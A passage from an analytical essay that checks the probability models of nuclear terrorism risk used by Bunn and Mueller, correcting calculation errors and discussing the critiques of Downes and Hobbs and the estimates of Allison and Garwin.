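Multiplying single-try probabilities amounts to assuming that every failure leads to capture. That assumption may be right for some hurdles. A buyer of stolen uranium, as Bunn notes, risks dealing with a con artist, a killer or a government agent, and may not get a second chance. The assumption is much less plausible for technical work, where a workshop can scrap a bad part and make another. A better estimate would sort the 20 hurdles into those that allow another try and those that don't.

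Selection also raises the odds. If one group in 100 has a 90% chance of clearing each of 20 hurdles and the others have a 50% chance, the average chance of clearing all of them is about one in 820. Multiplying the average pass rates instead gives about one in 900,000.

### Six attempts in ten years

Bunn instead counts groups and attempts. In his example, two groups are capable of nuclear terrorism, and each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes.

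| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of getting the material | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20. A group with the material then has a 0.4 chance of making a working bomb and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. The yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%. The risk over ten years is 29%, from the retry formula with p = 0.056 and n = 6. Some of the printed equations contain slips (one has 0.5 instead of 0.05), but these results are correct.

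Bunn miscalculates the effect of one hypothetical policy, a counterterrorism effort that removes 20% of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. He reports that it lowers the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%, but he starts from 0.034, which is the yearly risk, instead of 0.056, the chance of success per attempt. With the correct figure, the risk falls to 15%, about half its original level.

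Repeated attempts account for very little of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates. Making six attempts instead of one raises the risk about fivefold, whereas Bunn's chance of success per attempt is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Bunn has only three stages after the decision to try, and the probability for each covers everything the group does to complete it, including any retries, which Mueller's series of 20 hurdles does not allow for.

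Bunn assumes that a failed attempt neither removes the group nor makes its next attempt harder, which favors the attacker. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the group, and no new group took its place, the ten-year risk would be about 17% instead of 29%. If every failure ended the group, the risk would be 11%. The 29% estimate still holds if new groups replace the old ones, but it is too low if groups learn from failure. If the two groups made three attempts each, and each group's chance of success rose by two percentage points after every failure, the risk would be 38%.

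The number of attempts is uncertain too. Bunn counts three to six known cases in 15 years, which for two groups means a 10–20% chance of an attempt per group per year. He uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. The known cases alone would give a ten-year risk of 11–21%.

The example also fixes the share of attempts that take each route, although Bunn expects terrorists to choose the method they think most likely to work. If groups always chose insider theft, the ten-year risk would be 41%. Better security that halved insider theft's chance of success would reduce the risk to 23% if groups kept using it, but only to 29% if they switched to the next best route. Downes and Hobbs cite a real case of switching, in which metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination attempts, which killed about as many people.

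### What the record can and cannot settle

Downes and Hobbs argue that nobody can meaningfully quantify the risk of nuclear terrorism, because there is too little relevant data to calibrate expert judgement. They add that models of this type treat all groups alike, put the steps in a fixed order, and require the analyst to supply the terrorists' choices, which a good model should predict. They still value such models for organising an argument and showing where analysts disagree. Their criticism applies equally to the formulas above, since p and c both depend on how attackers respond.

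Their comparison of estimates also confuses probabilities per attempt, per year and per decade. It gives a range of annual probabilities from one in three billion to more than one in two, but the lower figure is Mueller's chance per attempt, and the upper one is Allison's estimate for a decade, which works out at about 7% a year. It also treats Bunn's 30% for the black market as an annual likelihood, but that figure is a share of attempts, and the annual figure per group is 9%. Correcting the units hardly narrows the range, which remains a factor of several hundred million.

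The known attempts are too few to show which of the two models is right. Even if all six were real and all failed, the true chance of success per attempt could be as high as 39% (at the usual 95% confidence level) or as low as Mueller's estimate.

The years since then are slightly more informative. There was no terrorist nuclear attack in the 20 years after Bunn's article. The chance of that was 50% at a risk of 3.4% a year and nearly 100% on Mueller's figure, so the outcome was about twice as likely under Mueller's estimate as under Bunn's. It is much stronger evidence against the estimate of the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Congress in 2007 that the risk of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of 19 years without one was about 1.4%.

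Allison's estimate of a more than 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in a decade implied a less than 25% chance of two decades without one. In a 2018 article for NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, he accepted that it was fair to ask whether he had been wrong. But his estimate assumed that governments would do no more than they were already doing, and Downes and Hobbs report that states spent billions of dollars on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016. Improved barriers may be part of the reason no attack occurred.
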